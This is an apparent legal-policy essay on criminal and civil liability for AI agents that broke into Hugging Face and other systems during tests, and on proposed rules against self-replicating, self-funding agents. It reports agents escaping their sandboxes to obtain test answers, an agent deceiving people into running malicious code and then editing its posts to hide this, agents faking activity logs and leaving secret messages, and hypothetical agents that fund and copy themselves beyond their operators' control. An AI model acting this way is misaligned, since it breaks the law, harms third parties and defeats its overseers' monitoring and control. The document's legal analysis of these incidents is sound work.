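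On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement.

The models in these cases were trying to complete test tasks, not to get money or computers to run on. OpenAI's models were looking for the test answers. The intrusions are therefore poor evidence of how an agent would fund itself, but they are a good test case for corporate liability, because the same legal questions would arise if the agents had taken GPU time.

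The agents' conduct would plainly have been criminal if a human had done the same. They reached five customer datasets, and section 1030(a)(2) requires only that a person obtain information through unauthorised access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya agrees in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the CFAA would probably cover a human who did this.

OpenAI would also find it harder than Perplexity did to argue that somebody else had accessed the computers. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's research environment during an OpenAI test, and no customer had asked for it. A court could reasonably hold that any access to Hugging Face's systems was by OpenAI.

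The prosecutor would still need to show that an employee intended the attack on Hugging Face. The staff who ran the test wanted the models to attack practice targets, and nothing public suggests that any of them wanted an attack on the company itself. If none did, there is no employee's hacking offence to attribute to their employer under respondeat superior.

Cohen and colleagues think a charge of reckless damage is plausible, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards. They cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a car owner claimed that a remote software update had damaged his car. The judge allowed his CFAA claim to proceed although Porsche had not meant to cause damage. But Porsche had meant to access the car's computer, since it sent the update there. Morris also intended the access but not the damage, whereas OpenAI says it intended neither.

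A prosecutor's best case may rest on what OpenAI's employees knew in the weeks before the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already got out and were misusing other people's resources. Criminal law treats ignoring a sign very differently from missing it. An employee who saw that agents were inside a stranger's computers and started the next run anyway would be close to intending what followed, while one who overlooked the warning would be careless at worst. California is bringing a civil case, so it can plead both.

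English prosecutors would find it no easier to charge the company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act applies, and suggests that Parliament may need to consider an offence of recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system. The offence of failure to prevent fraud does not cover hacking.

The Fraud Act might not have covered a British incident that involved lying. Between 25 and 28 July, an agent that AISI was testing invented accounts to make its work look popular and messaged real people to get them, or their AI assistants, to run malicious code. Lowenstein Sandler lists misrepresentation among the legal issues. But the Act is limited to money and other property, and the agent appears to have been seeking access. AISI had deliberately connected the agent to the internet, but that does not show that any researcher intended the lies.

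### The official response

Executive Order 14409 gives priority to CFAA cases involving AI and is dated 2 June 2026, about a month before the attack. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first, but only Congress can change what the CFAA requires them to prove. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect when they conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face exposure that "did not exist just a few months ago". The order's wording also assumes that a person is using the AI system to break the law, so it fits an operator who directs a break-in much better than a company whose test went wrong.

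Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Combs (2026) reported on 23 July, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI had declined to comment. No criminal charge against OpenAI, Anthropic or their employees appears to have followed.

State officials moved faster, using other laws. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show it could run them safely. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) mentions possible breaches of consumer-protection and data-privacy law. Alabama, one of the 15, subpoenaed the company on 24 August to find out whether its safety controls had broken the state's consumer law, according to Slabe and to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under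 Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, called the company's conduct reckless and asked for internal communications by 1 October. His last question was "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report on its findings.

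### A suit based on hacking law

The first suit came on 29 September, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small New York charity, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST wants an order forbidding the company and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026).

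LASST's case is based on California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code. The owner of a computer can sue under that section, but LASST doesn't own any of the computers involved. It therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets plaintiffs sue over practices that break almost any other law. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, so this diversion may count as a loss.

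The harder problem is that section 502 punishes people who act *knowingly*. LASST cites AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, which bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the complaint, "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

AB 316 bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but plaintiffs still have to prove their case. If thirty-two Californian pensioners sued the example operator for negligence, she couldn't argue that the agent had thought of the grandson scam by itself. They would have to show that she had been careless, and she could reply that she had taken reasonable precautions. In LASST's case, OpenAI can presumably avoid blaming its models' autonomy and instead deny that anyone at the company knew about the access. A judge will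 have to decide whether that denial amounts to the barred defence. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

### Why California pleads nuisance

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit on 16 November 2026. The front of the complaint lists two claims, public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither is a hacking claim, although the complaint calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face".

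A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the community shares, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. A defendant can create one through carelessness. California alleges in its unfair competition claim that OpenAI misled users and the public about how safely it ran its tests. The state must show that the statements were likely to deceive them, but not that OpenAI meant to do so. Neither claim requires proof that any human intended to enter Hugging Face's computers, and the state has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities.

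The change of theory also makes different facts important. The complaint says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Foreseeability would not be enough under the CFAA, but it matters a great deal in a nuisance case. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face*, adds that some agents reached other organisations' employee records, including birth dates and addresses. This pattern would help a jury decide whether the company should have been more careful, though it is little evidence of anyone's purpose.

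The complaint relies on the laws that a state attorney general ordinarily uses against companies, so it isn't an admission that hacking law cannot apply. These laws offer the remedies Bonta wants: an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests, the surrender of any profits, and penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two would together owe up to $400,000, which is very little for a company of this size. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a business misled. A million misled users would mean penalties of up to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

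Breaking into the servers of a single company, Hugging Face, looks more like a private wrong than an injury to the public, so California has to argue that the danger extends to everyone with a computer on the internet. Courts have also disagreed about how broadly public nuisance law applies. A California appeals court accepted a public nuisance claim in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one in 2021 against an opioid manufacturer.

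OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that California seemed to be singling it out over something every major AI laboratory had identified (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). His claim about other laboratories could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. It could also help California, because it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

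California and OpenAI also disagree about the company's transparency. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

For a self-funding agent, the unfair competition claim could be the more useful of the two. If the example operator ran her agent as a business in California and it cheated thirty-two pensioners, the state could seek the return of their $16,000 and up to $80,000 in penalties. She might object that the scam was not her practice because she neither took part in it nor knew about it, and California courts have been willing to consider that objection from employers. But the dispute would then be about her control over the agent rather than whether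 she intended a fraud.

### What the victims could claim

Hugging Face has not sued. Slabe writes that it partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, a sensible choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately.

If a victim did sue, it might first turn to the CFAA, because section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation claim compensation, usually if the loss is at least $5,000. To prove a violation, the victim must show the same intentional access as a prosecutor, though to a lower standard of proof. Section 1030(g) also rules out claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. Congress was thinking of ordinary bugs, but an AI company would probably argue that a model that unexpectedly hacks people is negligently designed software.

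A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. The victim has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and caused the loss by doing so. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they reduced a model's safeguards, what containment they relied on and who approved it. They suggest these records as a defence against accusations of recklessness, but the records would also be useful evidence of reasonable care if the reasons were good.

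American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, where nothing belonging to the victim was physically harmed. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by local businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak. A victim whose only loss is a $200,000 bill from security consultants could lose a negligence claim for the same reason, although section 1030(g) covers that sort of loss.

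Some scholars would make it easier for victims to hold developers liable. Gabriel Weil, whose work Slabe discusses, would make developers of the most advanced AI systems strictly liable for harm, as keepers of wild animals are, so taking care would be no defence.

Evidence may matter as much as legal doctrine. Lowenstein Sandler reports that after a human challenged its work, AISI's agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless. A victim trying to reconstruct what an agent did may therefore depend on records that the agent could not change, and most of those will belong to the company the victim is suing.

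### Whether to make it a crime

Damages move money from one company to another, and the two may prefer to settle quietly. Slabe's main argument for criminal liability is that a conviction publicly condemns what the company did. A court could also order the company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation and supervise its safety programme.

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would do this by changing how the law attributes conduct to companies. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, he would treat the system's conduct as the company's, much as courts treat an employee's. Slabe objects that this approach ignores how good the company's safeguards are and needs a way to establish a guilty state of mind. Diamantis would infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove.

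Anthropic's incidents illustrate the second problem. The company had told its models that they had no internet access, so the models had some reason to treat the computers they attacked as part of the exercise. A human contractor who honestly believed the computers were part of an exercise would not be guilty of hacking. If the law attributed the models' apparent beliefs to Anthropic along with their actions, the company might avoid conviction because it had misinformed them.

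Slabe proposes a new offence instead, modelled on the failure to prevent fraud. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include internal use, such as a laboratory's own tests. The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. That defence puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence, and a trial would examine its safeguards in public.

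American courts have previously punished people for failing to prevent an offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain because there were rats in one of its warehouses, even though he had delegated the cleaning. But his fine was $250, and the Court has generally been more willing to allow convictions without a guilty mind when the penalty is small. Slabe also cites the federal crime to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. That crime requires the failure to be wilful, whereas the offence Slabe proposes would convict a company that was merely careless.

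Another objection is practical: a conviction can hurt people who had no part in the offence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction three years later, too late to save its employees' jobs. A new offence might also discourage companies from investigating what their systems have done. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily and found intrusions that at least two of the victims had not noticed. Its lawyers might have advised against the search if each discovery could have led to a criminal charge. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by treating prompt disclosure as evidence of reasonable precautions, or by requiring companies to report such incidents.

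Slabe accepts that prosecutors would rarely win convictions and says that the aim is to change how companies behave. A similar British offence, failing to prevent bribery, gives this some support. Since 2011 it has led to few trials but some very large settlements, including a 2020 agreement by Airbus to pay about €991 million in the UK. Reasonable precautions are harder to define for an AI laboratory than for bribery, because companies have had decades to learn how employees pay bribes, while the first widely reported intrusions by AI agents under test are less than a year old.

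The offence would also apply to unexpected people. The company that released the example operator's open-weight model both developed and deployed it, so it could be charged if the agent did enough damage, even though it could not switch the agent off. The operator, who could have switched it off, might argue that she had not developed anything. A single month of stolen computing, worth $15,840, might not reach the threshold of harm.

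## What a separate rule against AI replication would add

An offence of failing to prevent harm would not apply to the fourth version of the example, because the agent earns its $15,840 a month from satisfied customers and harms no one. A replication red line would apply as soon as that agent copied itself without a human's approval, which is why some people claim that such a rule would matter mainly for agents that fund themselves lawfully.

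### The redundancy argument

Hijacking a server, cheating a cloud provider and scamming pensioners are already crimes, so a rule forbidding an AI system to do them adds little. An agent that pays its way honestly breaks no existing law, so it is the only one of the example's four versions whose legal position a new rule would change.

The argument isn't quite right about the acts themselves, because some dubious ways of getting resources may not be crimes, such as draining a badly written cryptocurrency protocol, mining on GPUs the agent was allowed to use, or paying in full under a false name. But a ban on replication would be an odd way to deal with these, because an agent can do all three without copying itself. Amending the fraud and hacking statutes would be simpler.

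A new rule would also affect a lot of ordinary software. When an online shop's AI help desk gets busy, its cloud software may start more copies of the model without anyone approving each one, then shut them down at night. A rule that required a human to approve each copy would make this routine practice unlawful. If the rule accepted a general approval given in advance, an operator could comply by telling her agent to copy itself whenever it could afford to. Lawmakers would probably have to specify what a valid approval contains, such as how many copies the agent may make, where they may run and for how long.

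### When there is nobody to charge

The most serious objection is that calling the conduct "already a crime" means little if no human had the required state of mind. An operator who never imagined a break-in is guilty of neither hacking nor fraud, even if her agent's conduct exactly matches the statutes.

This is a good objection to the idea that existing law is complete, but a rule against replication doesn't automatically do better. The agent can't stand trial for copying itself either, so lawmakers have to name a human or a company as the defendant and choose a mental element. If they require intention, the new offence doesn't cover the sleeping operator, just as the CFAA doesn't. If they require only negligence, it covers her, but so would an offence of negligently letting an AI agent hack or defraud people. The wider coverage comes mostly from the lower mental element.

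Replication might be easier to prove, though. Proving that an operator foresaw a fraud means showing what she was thinking, but files and settings can show whether she gave an agent a wallet, a copy of its own weights and permission to rent servers. A second server running the same model is then fairly good evidence that the agent replicated.

### Acting before the harm

Criminal law can already apply before anyone has lost anything. American and English prosecutors can charge attempts, and two people who agree to use an AI agent to break into other people's servers can be guilty of conspiracy before it has broken into any. This is a reply to another objection, that fraud and hacking laws mostly apply after a loss, when the AI's copies may be impossible to recall.

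England also punishes people for preparing the tools. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. Section 6 of the Fraud Act covers a person who merely has a program for use in a fraud, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. An operator who built an agent for the grandson scam could therefore be guilty before switching it on.

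Civil courts can act early too. In the United States, section 1345 of the federal criminal code lets the government seek an injunction against a person who is committing or about to commit wire fraud. Prosecutors used it in 2011 against Coreflood, a program that had infected hundreds of thousands of computers and stolen banking passwords. They sued thirteen unidentified people, and the judge let the government replace the servers that controlled the program and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop it. The case is an encouraging precedent for stopping software whose operators can't be found. But an AI agent that makes its own decisions may have no equivalent of the few known servers that sent Coreflood its commands.

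Most of these powers also depend on a guilty human. An operator can't conspire with her agent, because a conspiracy needs two people. Section 3A requires a belief that somebody will commit an offence, and an agent that hacks unprompted doesn't commit one. The English High Court can impose a serious crime prevention order on a person who has made a serious offence easier to commit. It generally has to ignore what she intended, but a person must still have committed the offence or been likely to commit it. Attempt, conspiracy and injunctions are therefore a good answer to the objection when the operator wants the crime, but a poor one when she isn't paying attention.

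Existing fraud and computer misuse laws don't help with an agent that acquires its resources legally. An American judge will normally issue a search warrant only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. If an agent has spread to 200 servers using money it earned legally, police who want to locate all the copies have no crime to put on the application. A replication offence would give them one, which may matter more than the punishment, since the practical aim is to find the copies and switch them off.

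Hiring more investigators would probably do more against the three dishonest versions than creating another offence. Few frauds in England and Wales lead to a charge, and the Ukrainian police took a year to arrest the alleged cryptojacker, although the conduct was already illegal in both cases. A new statute would not reduce the backlog of cases unless it came with money for people to enforce it.

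### Software that doesn't fear prison

A third objection is that punishment deters people and not software. This is equally true of a new offence, because either kind of law has to work through the people who build agents, run them or rent servers to them.

A law can influence the software itself if developers make the software obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues note in *Law-Following AI* that the leading AI companies already instruct their agents to do so. An agent that reliably followed the law would refuse to hijack a server or run a scam, and it would look for honest work if its budget ran low. But it would have no legal reason to refuse to copy itself. As developers get better at making agents obey existing law, a larger share of any remaining replication should therefore be lawful. The same agent would presumably obey a law against unapproved copying, even without fearing a penalty.

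That makes the redundancy argument seem less dismissive, because it shows that lawful self-funding is the main *act* a new rule would newly forbid. This is a reason to ask whether the act is dangerous enough to forbid. Theft law protects owners, and an agent that funds itself lawfully takes nothing from them. But the scientists who proposed the red lines were worried about losing control, and 200 copies that nobody can find are no easier to switch off if they pay for their resources lawfully.

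### California's billion-dollar threshold

Some legislators have already based laws on what an AI system does instead of what a human intended. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

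According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
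- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item applies even without a guilty mind. Theft includes theft by false pretences, so the grandson scam would qualify even if no human intended it. The third doesn't require anything like a crime, so in principle it could include an agent that earned its own money and escaped its operator's control.

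In practice, the amounts are too high to cover either scams or stolen computing power. To reach them, an agent would have to scam more than two million pensioners out of $500 each in one incident, or steal the use of more than 63,000 eight-GPU servers for a month. An honest agent might never cause any loss, however many copies of itself it made.

SB 53 requires the developer to plan for the risk that an AI system will steal or escape and to report certain incidents, but it also doesn't forbid the theft or escape itself. A large developer that fails to plan or report as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The example operator, who only runs a model that somebody else trained, has no duties under SB 53.

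### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was reportedly exempt

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why he may have been right. Three of the four kinds of incident listed in the law require actual harm. One of these three is the theft of a model's weights, which is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If an agent copied its own secret weights to a server in another country and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report this as a theft of weights.

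The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. No harm is required, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. Arnold and Llerena thought each of these elements was uncertain, and that the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest to show because the intrusion had caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

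California's AI law excludes some safety evaluations, but METR's *Frontier AI regulations* notes that the exclusion applies only to the deception category. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says the law exempts the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

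The case for reporting has also become stronger since Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, a later independent report found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer, although the company could still dispute that it increased catastrophic risk.

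The high threshold was partly a late compromise. A September 2025 analysis for a California State Assembly committee records amendments that limited some reportable incidents to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI opposed the bill at the time but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. Three of the four reporting triggers in FRONTIER, a federal bill, require no harm, according to the post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

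A reporting requirement would suit the case of the honest agent because nobody would have to decide in advance whether earning money is dangerous, and the government would learn that an agent had escaped before anyone lost anything. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later policy, but the law can't do that for incidents that nobody has to report.

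### New York's rewritten law

Older descriptions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are now misleading. *RTFB the RAISE Act* quotes wording that covered an AI model's conduct if the same conduct by a human would be any crime under the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. That would have included identity theft, computer offences and ordinary theft, but only in connection with very large harms.

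Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026. It repeals the earlier version and adopts California's definitions almost word for word, including the $1 billion threshold and the shorter list of crimes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's version is stricter in some ways. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a large one must file a statement identifying itself and its main owners before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator can also make further rules, a power that California's agency largely lacks. But the replacement cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a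 first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Both laws could disappear. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that a federal policy of challenging state AI laws is likely to target them. While they are in force, they add to existing duties without replacing any, so a developer that complies with them can still face a fraud charge. Neither law prohibits replication or lawful self-funding.

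### A draft ban on learning to earn money

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the UK Parliament by the campaign group ControlAI, is the text that deals most directly with honest earnings. It would prohibit the development of any AI system capable of overpowering or evading the army, the police and the government. It would also restrict four "precursor skills" that might indicate such a system is getting close, including hacking, manipulating people and developing dangerous technology.

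The fourth is "financial resource acquisition capability", which the bill defines as the ability to get or control money, credit or "revenue-generating activity" independently, on a scale that would pay for things such as servers or staff. The agent doesn't have to obtain the money illegally. It counts as independent if the humans involved do little more than approve its decisions as a formality or carry out its instructions.

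The definition has no minimum amount. An agent that earned $22 could buy an hour on the example server, so even one that earns very little from freelance work might have the skill to some degree. The offences depend on *improving* the skill. Section 7 makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to facilitate the development of superintelligence, including activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Recklessness is also enough, and under the bill it includes failing to consider a risk that a reasonable person would have considered. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

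Read literally, this would cover a small company that trains an agent to run online shops for their owners without supervision, even though its founders might have no interest in superintelligence. Regulations under the bill would have to be proportionate to the risk, and prosecutors would presumably use some judgement, but the wording of the offence doesn't protect the founders.

Yet the bill might not stop the example operator. She downloads a finished model and puts it to work, which doesn't count as improving a precursor skill unless her changes make the model materially better at earning money. The offence of operating a system applies only to superintelligence. Replication isn't one of the four precursor skills, though ministers could add it. The bill therefore covers earning money but not copying, the reverse of the IDAIS red line.

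The bill would give a minister unusually wide powers to intervene early. The minister could order a person to stop using an AI system for up to six months, and renew the order, if one of the system's precursor skills was approaching a level that threatened national security. The person need not have broken any rule. But the order would have to go to whoever developed or operates the system, so it would do little against an agent whose operator had disappeared.

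### Four ways to write the rule

ControlAI's bill places duties mainly on developers. A legislature worried about the example agent could place them on other parties instead, and that choice would determine which of the four versions the rule covered.

**An offence of release.** The broadest option would make it a crime to release an agent that can obtain money and servers and copy itself without human help. In all four versions, the operator would be guilty from the day she started the agent, so prosecutors could charge her before it stole anything.

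The ability is hard to define. The Polish developer's agent made $1.11 in a month, but the same program might cover its costs with next year's model, so installing an update could make him a criminal. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether publishing an open-weight model counts as release. Counting it could ban the publication of most capable models, while excluding it would leave out the company whose weights made the agent possible.

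A bill in the New York State Senate calls an AI system "uncontained" once so many people have reproduced the essential parts of its source code that controlling its use is practically impossible. An offence aimed at release has to apply before that point, because punishing the publisher afterwards does not recall the copies.

**A duty to keep the agent stoppable** would let an operator have her agent earn money and even copy itself, provided she could still switch off every copy. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would similarly have required developers to maintain a kill switch, Mission Local reports. In 2025 a State Assembly committee proposed that developers merely disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but SB 53 as enacted leaves this out.

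In the break-in version, the operator would breach the duty as soon as the agent was running on a machine she couldn't switch off. She would also breach it if the agent opened an account under an invented name and she couldn't close it. In the honest version, she would comply if the server was in her name and she had the password. She would be in breach if the agent rented its second server with bitcoin from a provider that asks for no name and kept the password to itself, even though the agent had cheated nobody. The self-copying video servers that Dogariu and Pouwelse designed would comply for now, but probably not once the researchers put code changes to a vote.

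An operator's power to stop her agent is not much use if she never checks on it. The agent could run scams from an account in her own name without breaking this rule until somebody complained. Lawmakers could partly fix this by requiring the agent to shut down unless a human renews its permission, say every 30 days. That would also deal with an operator who dies or loses interest, as long as the agent obeys the deadline.

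Slabe's proposal for a failure-to-prevent offence concerns companies, but a legislature could extend it to individual operators. An operator would be guilty if her agent did something that would be theft, fraud or hacking if a human did it, unless she had taken reasonable precautions. Spending limits, a list of permitted websites and a person who reads the logs might be enough. The operator in the example gave her agent a small budget but stopped monitoring it, so she would struggle to defend herself in the first three versions of the example. She would not be guilty in the fourth, because her agent did nothing that would be a crime if a human did it.

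This design directly addresses the objection about the missing defendant. It still applies after the harm has occurred, though the prospect of a conviction might persuade operators to take precautions earlier.

O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights or legal personhood, and require developers to design agents that rigorously obey the law. Such an agent would refuse to commit a crime even if its operator ordered it to. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", loyal agents that break the law whenever doing so benefits their principal and they expect to get away with it.

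They mention fines and civil liability as ways to enforce the duty. For high-stakes uses, they would also require deployers to show beforehand that an agent follows the law. They suggest technical measures to keep henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. Their case is strongest for AI agents used by governments, and they are unsure when such requirements are justified elsewhere. A freelance coding agent that controls little money is not their main concern.

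If the design worked, only the honest version of the example would remain. But a law-abiding agent can still act on a mistaken belief, as Anthropic's models did when they attacked real computers after being told they had no internet access. It would also face questions that lawyers can't answer. The Supreme Court left it unclear whether Daniel Marsh commits wire fraud if he pays in full, and the agent would have to decide before submitting the form. O'Keefe and colleagues would accept an agent that sometimes takes a legal risk, and would focus on the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also try to train it to stop obeying the law.

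| Design | Versions of the example it catches | What it misses | Harmless conduct it would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence of releasing a self-sustaining agent | All four, from the first day | Agents that become able to support themselves only after release | Experiments with self-funding agents, and perhaps publishing open-weight models |
| Duty to keep the agent stoppable | The break-in, and any other version in which a copy runs beyond the operator's control | Crimes by an agent that she could stop but doesn't watch | File-sharing or archiving agents built so that no single person can take them down |
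| Failure-to-prevent offence | The break-in, the unpaid account and the scam, once they have happened | Honest work | Nothing directly, though unclear standards might put people off running useful agents |
| Duty to build law-following agents | The break-in, the unpaid account and the scam, if the design works | Honest work, and agents that someone has retrained to ignore the law | Trivial breaches that the police would overlook in a human, if the list of laws is too long |

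Only the first two designs affect the honest agent, and the duty to keep it stoppable restricts people much less. They could still run agents that earn money, and the duty would forbid only what alarms supporters of red lines, an agent that nobody can turn off. Combined with a failure-to-prevent offence, it would cover most of what the example agent might do. A law-following design would make both rules more effective, because the agent would refuse to put a copy where nobody could turn it off.

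All four designs depend on finding a developer or an operator within the country's jurisdiction. ControlAI's bill would not apply to activities carried out wholly outside the UK, and no statute can make an unknown operator on another continent respond. The company that rents out the server is usually easier to find. Under ControlAI's bill, large computing providers would have to record each customer's identity and, as far as they knew it, the purpose of the computing. Any provider would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its machines for an offence under the bill. A similar duty to identify customers and cut off agents that no human will vouch for could stop an honest agent whose operator had vanished, but not an agent running on a hijacked server without the owner's knowledge.
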